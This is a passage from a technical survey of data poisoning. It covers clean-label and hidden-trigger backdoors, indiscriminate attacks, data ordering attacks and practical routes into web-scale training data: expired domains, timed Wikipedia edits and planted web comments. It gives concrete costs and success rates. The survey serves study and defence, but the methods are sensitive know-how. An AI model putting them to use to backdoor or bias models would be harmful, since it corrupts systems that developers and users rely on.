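Merely adding the trigger to correctly labelled images of the attacker's class hardly works. Even with 1,250 poisoned images, a quarter of the class, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. In the small model, such images pull weakly on $v$ because their own features already favour the correct label. If those features give an image a score of +5, its pull is only $\sigma(-5)$, or 0.007. A mislabelled image with a score of −5 pulls about 150 times as hard.

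Turner and colleagues therefore made the images harder to classify before adding the trigger. One method used a generative model to blend each image slightly towards another class. The other changed the pixels slightly to increase a separately trained network's loss, as in an adversarial example. The changes averaged about 5 brightness levels out of 255 per colour value, so a person would still accept the label. In the small model, lowering the score from +5 to −1 makes the pull about 110 times as strong.

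The pixel changes worked better than the blending. Turner and colleagues suggested that the blended images were blurry and had few clear features of any class. A network can fit such an image with a link to the trigger that is too weak to override the clear features of a normal photograph. In the small model, a poison whose features give a score of 0 is well fitted once $v$ reaches 3, but a test image that normally scores −5 would then still score −2. Turner and colleagues tested this idea by adding random noise to the poisons. A little noise made the attack stronger, but a lot made it fail. *HaS-Nets* (2020) separately tested the blending method with a quarter of the target class poisoned, and reports success rates of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on a dataset of clothing images at one setting, but failure on both at a weaker one.

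With pixel changes and a clearly visible trigger, 75 poisons gave a success rate above 50% for half of the classes. Turner and colleagues then made the trigger much fainter and placed it in all four corners of the image, so that data augmentation would not remove it. This version needed about 300 poisons (0.6% of the training set). Switching to the full-strength trigger at test time raised the success rate to nearly 100% wherever the faint one had worked more than 20% of the time.

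Clean accuracy dropped only when every training image of the class was poisoned. The network then misclassified all clean images of that class, because the trigger alone had been enough to identify the class during training.

### Hidden triggers

A defender could find even a faint trigger in the training data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) removes the trigger from the poisons. It adapts feature collision, replacing the single target with many images that have the trigger pasted on. These images come from a *source class*, the class that the attacker wants the network to misclassify. The poisons look like ordinary images of the attacker's class, but the network's frozen layers give them nearly the same features as the triggered source images. The last layer therefore learns to respond to the trigger, although no training image contains it.

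A poison that matched only one triggered image would be of little use on others, so at every step the attack draws new source images and puts the trigger in random places on them. It then pairs each poison with a triggered image that is nearby in feature space and reduces the distance between their features.

Saha and colleagues added 100 poisoned images to 1,600 clean ones from two classes, a poisoning rate of 5.9%. On source images with the trigger, a clean network's accuracy was 98.7% and the poisoned network's was 43.7%. The poisoned network's accuracy on clean images was still 98.2%. Poisoning with visible triggers and false labels reduced accuracy on triggered images to 42.4% in the same test, so hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly less effective. But the victim trained only the last layer, on features that the attacker knew. In a variant that used features from an earlier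 layer, accuracy on triggered images was 50% when the victim trained one layer and 65% when it trained three.

Hidden triggers first worked on networks trained from scratch when Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, replaced feature collision with gradient matching. The poisons again come from the attacker's class. Their training gradient has to point the same way as the gradient of

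$$A(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} L\big((x_j + p,\; y_{\text{adv}}),\, \theta\big)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_K$ are training images from the source class and $x_j + p$ is such an image with the trigger pasted on. Averaging over many images makes the attack work on new images of the class, whereas the original gradient matching attack was aimed at one.

This alone succeeded only 34% of the time on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons (1% of the training set) and changes of up to 16 levels per colour value. Souri and colleagues added two steps. They chose base images with large gradients, which have more effect on training, and they retrained their substitute network on the poisoned data four times while computing the poisons, so that it stayed closer to what the victim's network would become. Together, these steps raised the success rate to 85%. The full attack succeeded 25% of the time with 50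 poisons and 50% of the time with 100. Halving the permitted change to 8 levels lowered the success rate with 500 poisons to 37%.

On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 44% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.05%. Clean accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.8%. This is a larger drop than in most backdoor experiments, but a developer without a clean network for comparison might not notice it.

The table compares the attacks in the settings where they were strong. The datasets differ, so the success rates are only a rough guide.

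| Attack | Labels | Trigger in the poisons | Victim trains | Poison count (rate) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, sunglasses | wrong | visible | all layers | 57 (0.01%) | about 90% |
| Turner and colleagues | correct | faint | all layers | 300 (0.6%) | up to nearly 100% |
| Saha and colleagues | correct | absent | last layer | 100 (5.9%) | 56% |
| Souri and colleagues | correct | absent | all layers | 500 (1%) | 85% |

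Souri and colleagues also tested the three clean-label attacks under the same rules, training from scratch with 1% of the images poisoned. Their attack succeeded 80% of the time, and the other two about 4%. The rules did not suit the older attacks, because Saha and colleagues had designed theirs for fine-tuning, and Souri and colleagues had to weaken Turner and colleagues' poisons to keep them within the pixel limit.

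### Backdoor and targeted attacks compared

Backdoor attacks, like adversarial examples, require the attacker to alter the input, which Shafahi and colleagues considered a weakness. This requirement rules out some attacks. For example, someone who wants a filter to block a competitor's email usually can't edit that email. However, the attacker doesn't have to know the input in advance and can reuse the backdoor, while a targeted attack usually works on only one image.

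Backdoor attacks and attacks on single images need similar numbers of poisons under similar conditions. Both have been tested on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 500 clean-label poisons and pixel changes limited to 16 levels. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of attempts against single images, and Sleeper Agent succeeded on 85% of triggered images from a whole class. The backdoor was harder to create, however, because it needed the two extra steps. Both kinds of attack need far fewer poisons when the attacker can use false labels.

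How well an attack works across architectures depends mainly on whether the attacker computed the poisons on a particular network. Goldblum and colleagues therefore divide backdoors into model-agnostic and model-specific ones. Chen and colleagues made their poisons without a network, so they didn't have to guess the victim's architecture. Sleeper Agent poisons computed on a single ResNet-18 worked only about 30% of the time on other architectures. Computing them on several networks, none with the victim's architecture, raised this to 54%. Targeted attacks that use gradient matching are also less effective on architectures other than the one used to compute the poisons.

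### Why influence functions play little part

An attacker who pastes a visible trigger onto mislabelled images can already predict the network's response well enough, because the poisoned images all push the network in the same direction and the clean data hardly counteract them. The poisoned images also directly demonstrate the behaviour the attacker wants, as the rewritten answers do in the abstention experiments.

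The estimate would not be very useful here anyway. In the small model, no clean example contains the trigger, so before poisoning the loss is flat in the direction of $v$ and the Hessian cannot be inverted. Damping makes the calculation possible, but the predicted change in $v$ is then proportional to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the damping constant the attacker chose. A real network's loss is unlikely to be perfectly flat in this direction, but learning a trigger still changes the network's behaviour a lot, and influence functions approximate small changes.

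When the poisoned examples don't contain the trigger, the network can't learn directly from them to associate the trigger with the attacker's chosen label. The attacker must again predict how training on the poisons will change the network's behavior. Sleeper Agent does this with gradient matching and repeated retraining instead of influence functions.

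## Can poisoning lower a model's accuracy across the board?

Indiscriminate attacks can greatly reduce the accuracy of linear classifiers. With poisons equal to 3% of the clean data, one attack raised a spam classifier's error from 2.9% to 23.7%, even though the victim removed suspicious examples before training. Neural networks are harder to poison, and early attacks lowered their accuracy by only a few percentage points. A stronger attack from 2023 lowered an image classifier's accuracy by almost 14 points with the same amount of poison.

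### Poisons that pass the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked linear support vector machines trained to classify either Enron emails as spam or legitimate, or IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The victim first runs a filter that discards unusual examples. The paper considers five such filters. Two discard examples far from the centre of their class, measured either in all directions or only along the line between the two centres. The other three discard examples that a trained model fits badly, that have no close neighbours, or that lie outside the main directions in which the data vary.

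Each filter accepts some region of inputs, and the attacks look for poisons only inside that region. But the attacker can also influence the region, because the filter learns what is normal from training data that already contain the poisons. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang did this by placing the poisons close together. Poisons in a tight cluster all have close neighbours, and if there are enough of them, the model starts to fit them well. Clustering limits the attacker little, because for linear classifiers with two classes, copies of just two different points can often produce any model that poisoning can produce.

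The three attacks solve the bilevel problem in different ways. The *influence attack* extends the 2017 attack to raise the average test loss while keeping the poisons inside the accepted region. It is slow because every update requires multiplying by the inverse Hessian.

The *KKT attack*, named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, first chooses parameters $\theta^*$ that classify badly, for example by training a model on data with many flipped labels. It then looks for poisons that would make the victim's training end at $\theta^*$. For a convex loss, the gradients at $\theta^*$ must cancel:

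$$\sum_{z \in D} \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*) + \sum_{z \in P} \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*) = 0$$

Since $\theta^*$ is fixed, the attacker doesn't have to calculate how the trained parameters respond to a change in the poisons.

The *min-max attack* replaces the test loss with the training loss, so that attacker and victim compete over the same quantity:

$$\max_{P} \min_{\theta} \sum_{z \in D \cup P} L(z,\theta)$$

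The attacker repeatedly finds the acceptable point with the highest loss under the current model, adds it to the data and updates the model. This simple attack may only produce poisons that are hard to fit, while the loss on clean data stays low, and a filter that discards badly fitted examples would catch them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang therefore required every poison to have a low loss under the bad model $\theta^*$. Because $\theta^*$ fits these points much better than the current model does, learning them moves the victim towards $\theta^*$.

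The table shows the test error with poisons equal to 3% of the clean data.

| Attack | Enron | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 11.9% |
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% |

Older attacks that ignored the filters failed against them. On the Enron data, the influence attack was the slowest and weakest of the three.

### The first attacks on full-sized networks

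The KKT and min-max attacks rely on a convex loss. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) tried to find an attack that would also work on neural networks. They described poisoning as a *Stackelberg game*, a model from economics in which one player moves first and the other responds. Here the attacker chooses the poisons and the victim then trains on them. This is the bilevel problem with the order of moves made explicit. When they let the victim move first, the attack on a convolutional network lost more than half its effect.

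Lu and colleagues' attack, TGDA (total gradient descent ascent), alternates between one attacker step, which increases the loss on held-out data, and 20 ordinary training steps by the victim. The attacker's step uses the same inverse Hessian as the influence formula, computed with conjugate gradients. They trained a second network to turn clean training images into poisons, leaving the labels unchanged. Because they didn't optimise each poison separately, the running time doesn't grow with the number of poisons.

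With 3% poison, TGDA lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by 2.79 percentage points for logistic regression, 1.50 for a fully connected network and 1.11 for a convolutional one. On CIFAR-10, it lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points. These losses are small, but the alternative attacks had even less effect. Mislabelled images lowered the convolutional digit network's accuracy by 0.01 points. The unrolling attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues lowered it by 0.09 points and took 2,153 hours of computation, compared with 75 hours for TGDA. After a min-max attack, the network's accuracy rose slightly.

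Some earlier attacks had looked stronger because researchers tested them on small training sets. Lu and colleagues repeated two of these attacks on the digits 1 and 7, keeping the poison at 3% of the training data, and both became less effective as the training set grew.

### How much poison does a bad model need?

The small losses in accuracy could mean that the attacks were poor or that poisoning can't do much more. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) compared TGDA with an attacker who overwrites the network's parameters directly. The direct attack changed the convolutional digit network's parameters by 50% of their overall size and lowered its accuracy by 24.78 points. TGDA changed them more, by 74%, but in a much less harmful direction, and accuracy fell by only 1.11 points.

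They then asked how much poison it takes to reach a particular set of bad parameters. Let $w$ be those parameters and $\varepsilon$ the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. Training can end at $w$ only if the average gradients there cancel, as in the KKT attack:

$$g_{\text{clean}}(w) + \varepsilon\, g_{\text{poison}}(w) = 0$$

For logistic regression, this leads to a minimum amount of poison. Let $t = y\,w^\top x$, which is positive when $w$ classifies an example correctly and grows with its confidence. Multiplying the example's gradient by $w$ gives

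$$w^\top \nabla_w L = \frac{-t}{1+e^{t}}$$

These numbers must also cancel on average. A clean example that $w$ misclassifies has a negative $t$ and contributes a positive number, so the poisons have to contribute negative ones. But no poison can contribute less than about −0.28, the value at $t \approx 1.28$. A poison that $w$ classifies correctly with high confidence has almost no gradient, and one that $w$ misclassifies contributes a positive number.

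There is no such limit on the clean examples. One that $w$ misclassifies with $t = -5$ contributes 4.97, and it takes about 18 ideal poisons to balance it. In general, the attacker needs

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{w^\top g_{\text{clean}}(w)}{0.28}$$

whenever the numerator is positive. If it is negative, the formula sets no minimum, provided the attacker can choose inputs of any size.

Indiscriminate attacks are harder than targeted ones, partly because a model with low accuracy misclassifies many clean training examples, and each of them pulls the parameters back towards a better model. A targeted attacker can aim for parameters that misclassify one photograph and still fit the clean data, so the clean examples pull back very little. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang likewise explain that indiscriminate attacks have to change the model more than targeted ones. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected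 and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of computer vision in vehicles, adds that indiscriminate attacks usually require access to more of the data.

Lu and colleagues proved a similar minimum amount of poisoned data for networks with more than two classes, although meeting it doesn't guarantee success. In their experiments, they used the two-class formula because it predicted their results better. It gave thresholds between 0.98 and 2.48 times the amount of clean data for the bad parameters they tested. The proven minimum for ten classes is about a quarter as large. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the proven minimum is about a third of the amount of clean data, compared with 1.29 times that amount under the two-class formula.

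*Gradient Canceling* is a version of the KKT attack that also works on networks. To reach a chosen $w$, it starts with copies of clean training images and alters their pixels to minimize the length of $g_{\text{clean}}(w) + \varepsilon\, g_{\text{poison}}(w)$. The labels again stay the same, and the attack needs no inverse Hessian. The chosen $w$ comes from the attack that overwrites a network directly.

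The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points. In the first three columns of results, the poisons equal 3% of the clean data. Gradient matching is an adapted version of the targeted attack.

| Model and data | TGDA | Gradient matching | Gradient Canceling | Parameters overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 2.8 | 3.3 | about 23 | 70.9 |
| Fully connected network, digits | 1.5 | 2.8 | 6.1 | 20.0 |
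| Convolutional network, digits | 1.1 | 2.0 | 9.6 | 24.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 13.7 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 4.4 | 5.5 | 13.2 | 24.8 |

So the earlier attacks were far from the limit of what poisoning can do. The thresholds are also only partly reassuring, because they apply to reaching one exact set of parameters, and an attacker who only wants a worse model doesn't need to get that close. With 3% poison, the ResNet-18 lost 13.7 points of accuracy, nearly two thirds of what it lost when the attacker overwrote its parameters. Adding as many poisons as there were clean images increased the drop only to 18.3 points.

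The ResNet-18's error rate rose from about 5% to 19%, not far from the result on the Enron data. But Koh, Steinhardt and Liang kept their poisons inside the region that a filter accepts, whereas Gradient Canceling in its basic form can produce values outside the range of the clean data. When Lu and colleagues restricted the digit poisons to that range, the accuracy loss fell from about 23 points to 11.3 for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network. These losses are still several times those caused by TGDA, but a victim can prevent a good part of the damage just by checking the range of pixel values.

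### Altering nearly all the data

*Unlearnable examples* are training images altered slightly so that a network trained on them performs badly on normal images. People usually make them to protect their data. Someone who wants to stop companies from training on their photographs can alter every one before publishing it, whereas an attacker adds a few poisons to someone else's dataset.

Two methods from 2021 make opposite changes to the images. Huang and colleagues add a small change $\delta_i$ to each image that makes its loss as *low* as possible:

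$$\min_{\theta} \min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big((x_i+\delta_i, y_i),\theta\big)$$

The changes become an easy clue to the label, and the network learns them instead of the content of the photographs, much as a backdoored network learns a trigger. Ordinary test images don't contain the clue, so the network has little basis for classifying them.

Fowl and colleagues instead alter each image to make the loss of a fixed, trained network as high as possible, as in an adversarial example. An altered image of a dog may then contain faint features that the network associates with cats. A new network trained on such images learns to connect those features with the label "dog", which is wrong for real cats. Another paper by Fowl and colleagues from the same year uses gradient matching for the same purpose.

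Lu and colleagues tested the method of Huang and colleagues on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with different shares of altered images.

| Share of training images altered | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% |
| 40% | 93.10% |
| 60% | 91.90% |
| 80% | 86.85% |
| 100% | 19.93% |

Most of the effect disappears when a fifth of the images are clean. The clue is useless on those images, so the network has to learn their content to fit them, and what it learns also works on the test set. When Lu and colleagues used the same method as an ordinary poisoning attack with 3% poison, accuracy fell by only 0.19 points. The protection is therefore fragile for anyone whose unaltered photographs are also available. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues criticised this approach in 2022 for giving people a false sense of security.

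*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes that if a learner needs $n$ clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate on the order of $N/n$ poisons and no more. The researchers proved this in several special cases. If the conjecture holds, tasks that can be learned from few examples should be harder to poison, which fits the finding that poisoning lowers networks' accuracy less on handwritten digits than on CIFAR-10. However, the conjecture describes the strongest possible attack, and a particular attack may need far more poison. Unlearnable examples are an extreme case, since altering 80% of the images lowered accuracy by only 8 points.

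### Changing only the order

An attacker can also damage a model by changing the order of the training data, without altering the data itself. Training updates the parameters after each batch, so the result depends on the order of the batches as well as their content. Developers normally shuffle the examples so that the effects of order roughly even out.

Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, which starts at 0, and the loss on an example $x$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-x)^2$. Fifty examples have the value −1 and fifty have the value +1, so the average loss is lowest at $\theta = 0$. The model trains on one example per step with a learning rate of 0.1. If the two values alternate, $\theta$ ends at about 0.05. If the same examples are reordered so that all the −1s come first, $\theta$ ends at 0.99 and the average loss is almost twice the minimum.

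In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov and colleagues attacked neural networks by reordering their training data. The attacker estimates the loss on each example with a substitute model, then reorders the examples, for instance from low loss to high. A single epoch in a harmful order could slow learning or undo earlier progress. The researchers also created backdoors by selecting batches of clean examples whose combined gradient resembled that of a poisoned batch. This is similar to gradient matching, except that the attacker selects examples instead of altering them.

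Batch-ordering attacks are outside the usual definition of data poisoning because they leave every training example unchanged. The attacker also has to control the software that loads or shuffles the data, since someone who only publishes images or text on the web can't decide when a developer's training program will use them. This requirement makes batch ordering closer to model poisoning.

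## Can an attacker get poison into web-scale training data?

An attacker can get poison into public web datasets, sometimes cheaply. In 2023, an attacker could gain control of 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million images for $60 a year. A comment on someone else's web page also has a small but measurable chance of reaching a language model's training text. Some people appear to have tried to influence models through the web. Thousands of pages from one suspected campaign are in a large public web archive, but the published evidence doesn't show that they changed how any deployed model behaves.

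### How developers build a web corpus

A text corpus starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Many developers use Common Crawl, a public archive that releases about 2 billion pages a month. An extraction program then takes the readable text from each page and drops menus and code. Filters remove pages that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language, or scored too low by a quality classifier. Deduplication removes copies. Most poisoning experiments start with the poisons already in the training set, so they don't test whether the poisons would survive these steps.

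Maintainers of large image datasets often publish a list of web addresses, with a caption for each, instead of the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the images from the original sites. One such list, LAION-5B, covers five billion images, which take up several hundred terabytes.

### Expired domains

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues pointed out that the images at the listed addresses can change even though the list stays the same. Website owners only lease their domain names. When an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the domain and put a different image at each of its addresses on the list. Carlini and colleagues called this *split-view poisoning*, because the maintainer and the later user see different data. The attacker can't change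 the captions, and the attack doesn't affect anyone who has already downloaded the images.

The table shows how much of some datasets was on expired domains, and the minimum share that an attacker could have controlled for $1,000.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% |
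| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, so some of its domains had already expired by the time it was released. Some domains host many images and cost little, so an attacker who bought the domains with the lowest price per image could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for no more than $60 a year.

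To find out whether people still download these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests, answering them with error messages instead of images. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the images on their domains. By this measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads during the study.

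They also tested whether this much control would be enough to poison a model that learns to match images with captions. They picked ten photographs and a wrong label for each, such as "apple". For each label, they found 1,000 images in LAION-400M that had the label in their captions and were hosted on domains an attacker could buy. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced these images with the chosen photograph. The trained model gave the wrong label to six of the ten photographs. In a second test, they paired harmless images with captions for unsafe content, and an image generator's safety filter then flagged nine out of ten of them.

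Each attack used 1,000 poisoned image-caption pairs, or 0.00025% of the dataset. However, Carlini and colleagues ran all 20 attacks in a single training run, so the dataset contained up to 20,000 poisoned pairs, and the result comes from one model. The poisoned pairs would look wrong to anyone who compared the images with their captions, but nobody can check 400 million pairs by hand.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had already used this attack. They looked for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. They found one in CC-3M, but its new owner was a speculator who had replaced every image with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, but could inspect only a few thousand of its domains by hand. Changed images alone are poor evidence of an attack, because some 183 million of LAION-400M's images had changed at least slightly within about nine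 months of its release.

### Wikipedia snapshots

Many language-model corpora include Wikipedia, which doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live site but publishes snapshots of all its articles twice a month. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit at a random time is unlikely to reach a training set. But a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when the software copied it, even if an editor removes the text a minute later.

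In *frontrunning poisoning*, the attacker makes the edit shortly before the copy. The software copied the English articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, taking nearly a day. Using earlier snapshots, Carlini and colleagues could usually predict, to within about 30 minutes, when it would reach an article. Their estimates of the actual copying times could also be off by about 30 minutes, so they assumed that an attacker could predict the time to within an hour. In the 18 months of edits they examined, about 32% of the edits that editors reversed had stayed up for more than an hour.

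An edit fails if it is made after the article is copied for the snapshot, or if an editor reverses it before then. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the English snapshot if they were timed to best balance these two risks. The figure is more useful as the chance that a single edit succeeds than as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could poison, which is how they describe it. Poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would require an edit to every article, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia would limit or block such an attacker. At a 6.5% success rate, getting poison into 250 articles would take about 3,800 edits. An attacker interested in one subject might need only a few articles, and could try again whenever an editor reversed the change.

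Of the 35 other language editions that Carlini and colleagues examined, 22 were more vulnerable than the English one. The median vulnerability was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict. Models for these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia because there is less other text.

### What dataset maintainers changed

The standard remedy for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file produces a different code. The maintainer publishes a hash for each image, and the download program discards images that don't match. Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, who then added hashes to six datasets: CC-3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional hash check to the most popular download program.

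The check also rejects images with harmless changes, because any change to the file alters its hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had resized or re-encoded many of the rest. Developers who use the check lose more than half of the images they could still download. Three more datasets appeared after Carlini and colleagues first released their paper, and none provided hashes.

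For Wikipedia, they proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot while trusted editors remove vandalism. By their figures, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report a fix.

The paper's reviewers at a 2024 security conference objected that split-view poisoning works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so reveals no new kind of weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that these checks were missing for every large dataset of the previous decade. The reply is convincing about the practical risk, though the attack is easier to prevent than one that exploits how models learn. Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare pages with and no editors to review changes,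 so neither remedy helps there.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open corpus for training language models, while Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied whether an attacker could get poison into Common Crawl's data by posting comments on ordinary websites. The attacker doesn't need to control the sites or know which pages a developer will use.

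Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that poison gets from a web page into the final corpus. It multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page accepts text}) \times P(\text{text survives extraction}) \times P(\text{page survives filtering})$$

The second and third probabilities each apply only to pages that passed the step before.

Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In their saved copies, they replaced existing comments with their own question-and-answer pairs, which averaged 37.5 words. The extraction program used for Dolma 3 kept 71.9% of the inserted comments. The Dolma 3 filters then kept 5.5% of the remaining pages, and deduplication removed none of those.

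The table applies these rates to a million crawled pages.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | – | 1,000,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Inserted comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

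About 0.13% of the pages therefore end up in the corpus with the poison. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) At this rate, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues chose 250 because that many were enough to backdoor models in pretraining experiments by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

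Most of these attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. If the attacker tried only pages that have one, about 6,300 comments would be enough. About 2,600 would be enough if all the pages were in English and the other rates stayed the same. Automated commenting programs can post that many.

However, several of the assumptions favour the attacker. Graf and colleagues simulated the insertion because posting on real sites could have harmed their users. Automated posting worked on their own test copy of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with default settings that allow anonymous comments. Real sites often have spam filters and moderators, and the estimate assumes that a comment stays up until the crawler arrives. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comments accepted them without an account. An attacker who used only those pages would need to search about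 820,000 pages to place the same 6,300 comments. The filtering rates also come from a single corpus, and commercial developers may filter differently.

The estimate of 190,000 attempts is a better measure of the threat than the comparison Graf and colleagues stress, that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. That comparison is misleading about what one attacker can do, because it assumes an attacker who posts on every page with comments. Those pages make up 3.4% of a monthly crawl of 2 billion, or 68 million pages.

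Whether a comment survives filtering seems to depend more on the page it appears on than on its wording. Pages with their original comments survived 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with inserted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the comments several times, using the results of earlier rounds, but survival hardly improved. This is probably because the filters judge whole documents, and a short comment changes little in a long article. Graf and colleagues therefore suggest that developers extract comments separately and filter them more strictly, or compare crawls from different dates to find pages with new comments.

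### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Online advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they failed as a route into the corpus. An advertisement normally loads only when a browser runs the page's code. Common Crawl saves the page without running the code, so its copy contains an empty slot. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots in the archive and not one text advertisement. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the slots filled, but usually with a separate embedded page whose text the extraction program can't read. The little text that appeared directly in the page came from the advertising platform, not from advertisers.

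Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how well four kinds of poison survived this rewriting, using 257 to 310 documents for each kind.

| Poison | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A repeated instruction after a trigger | 1.0% |
| The trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
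| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed most of the triggers and nonsense, because the rewriting model replaces unusual strings with ordinary language. It kept about two-thirds of the biased claims, since a good paraphrase preserves meaning. The harmful answers in the third row also survived 70% of the time, although their triggers usually disappeared. Rewriting may therefore help defend against backdoors that depend on an odd phrase, but it protects much less against propaganda.

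### Retrieval and training

A false page can affect a chatbot's answers without being in its training data, because many chatbots search the web and copy text from the pages they find into the prompt. The developer can stop this by blocking the site, but blocking doesn't help once a model has trained on the page. Only training on the page is data poisoning, but news reports and researchers often use the term for pages retrieved by search too.

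The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who wrote a false article on his own website ranking himself as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots repeated the claim. They had almost certainly retrieved the article from the web rather than trained on it, as Schneier's title implies, because developers don't collect new pages, train a model on them and release it within a day.

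### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to poison language models is the Pravda network, a group of websites that automatically repost and translate pro-Russian material from state media and Telegram channels. VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference, described it in February 2024. In *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, counted 97 sites. Because the sites have no search function and are hard to read, it suspected that the network might be meant for language models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". It also considered other motives, such as saturating the internet with the same message or making a claim seem credible because many sources repeat it.

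The American Sunlight Project estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year, a figure that news reports often give as its total for 2024. The project counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published over 48 hours in early 2025, and scaled the average up to the whole network and a full year. The ten sites published between 3 and 1,112 articles each, so the average is uncertain. It may well be too low, because the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including one about the United States that published 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

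In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* adds that the chatbots identified the claims as disinformation 48% of the time and gave inconclusive answers 18% of the time.

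Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. In April 2025 they asked four chatbots 13 questions several times each, from Britain and Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, often with a warning that the claim was unverified. Almost all of these citations were in answers to questions about obscure details that few sources besides Pravda had covered. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the cause was "data voids", topics with little reliable information, rather than successful grooming.

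They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all of its questions, for using questions designed to get around safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false among those that repeated it. The last criticism is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's breakdown, which lists such answers separately. The choice of questions may explain much of the difference between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues tested few questions, all on a single day.

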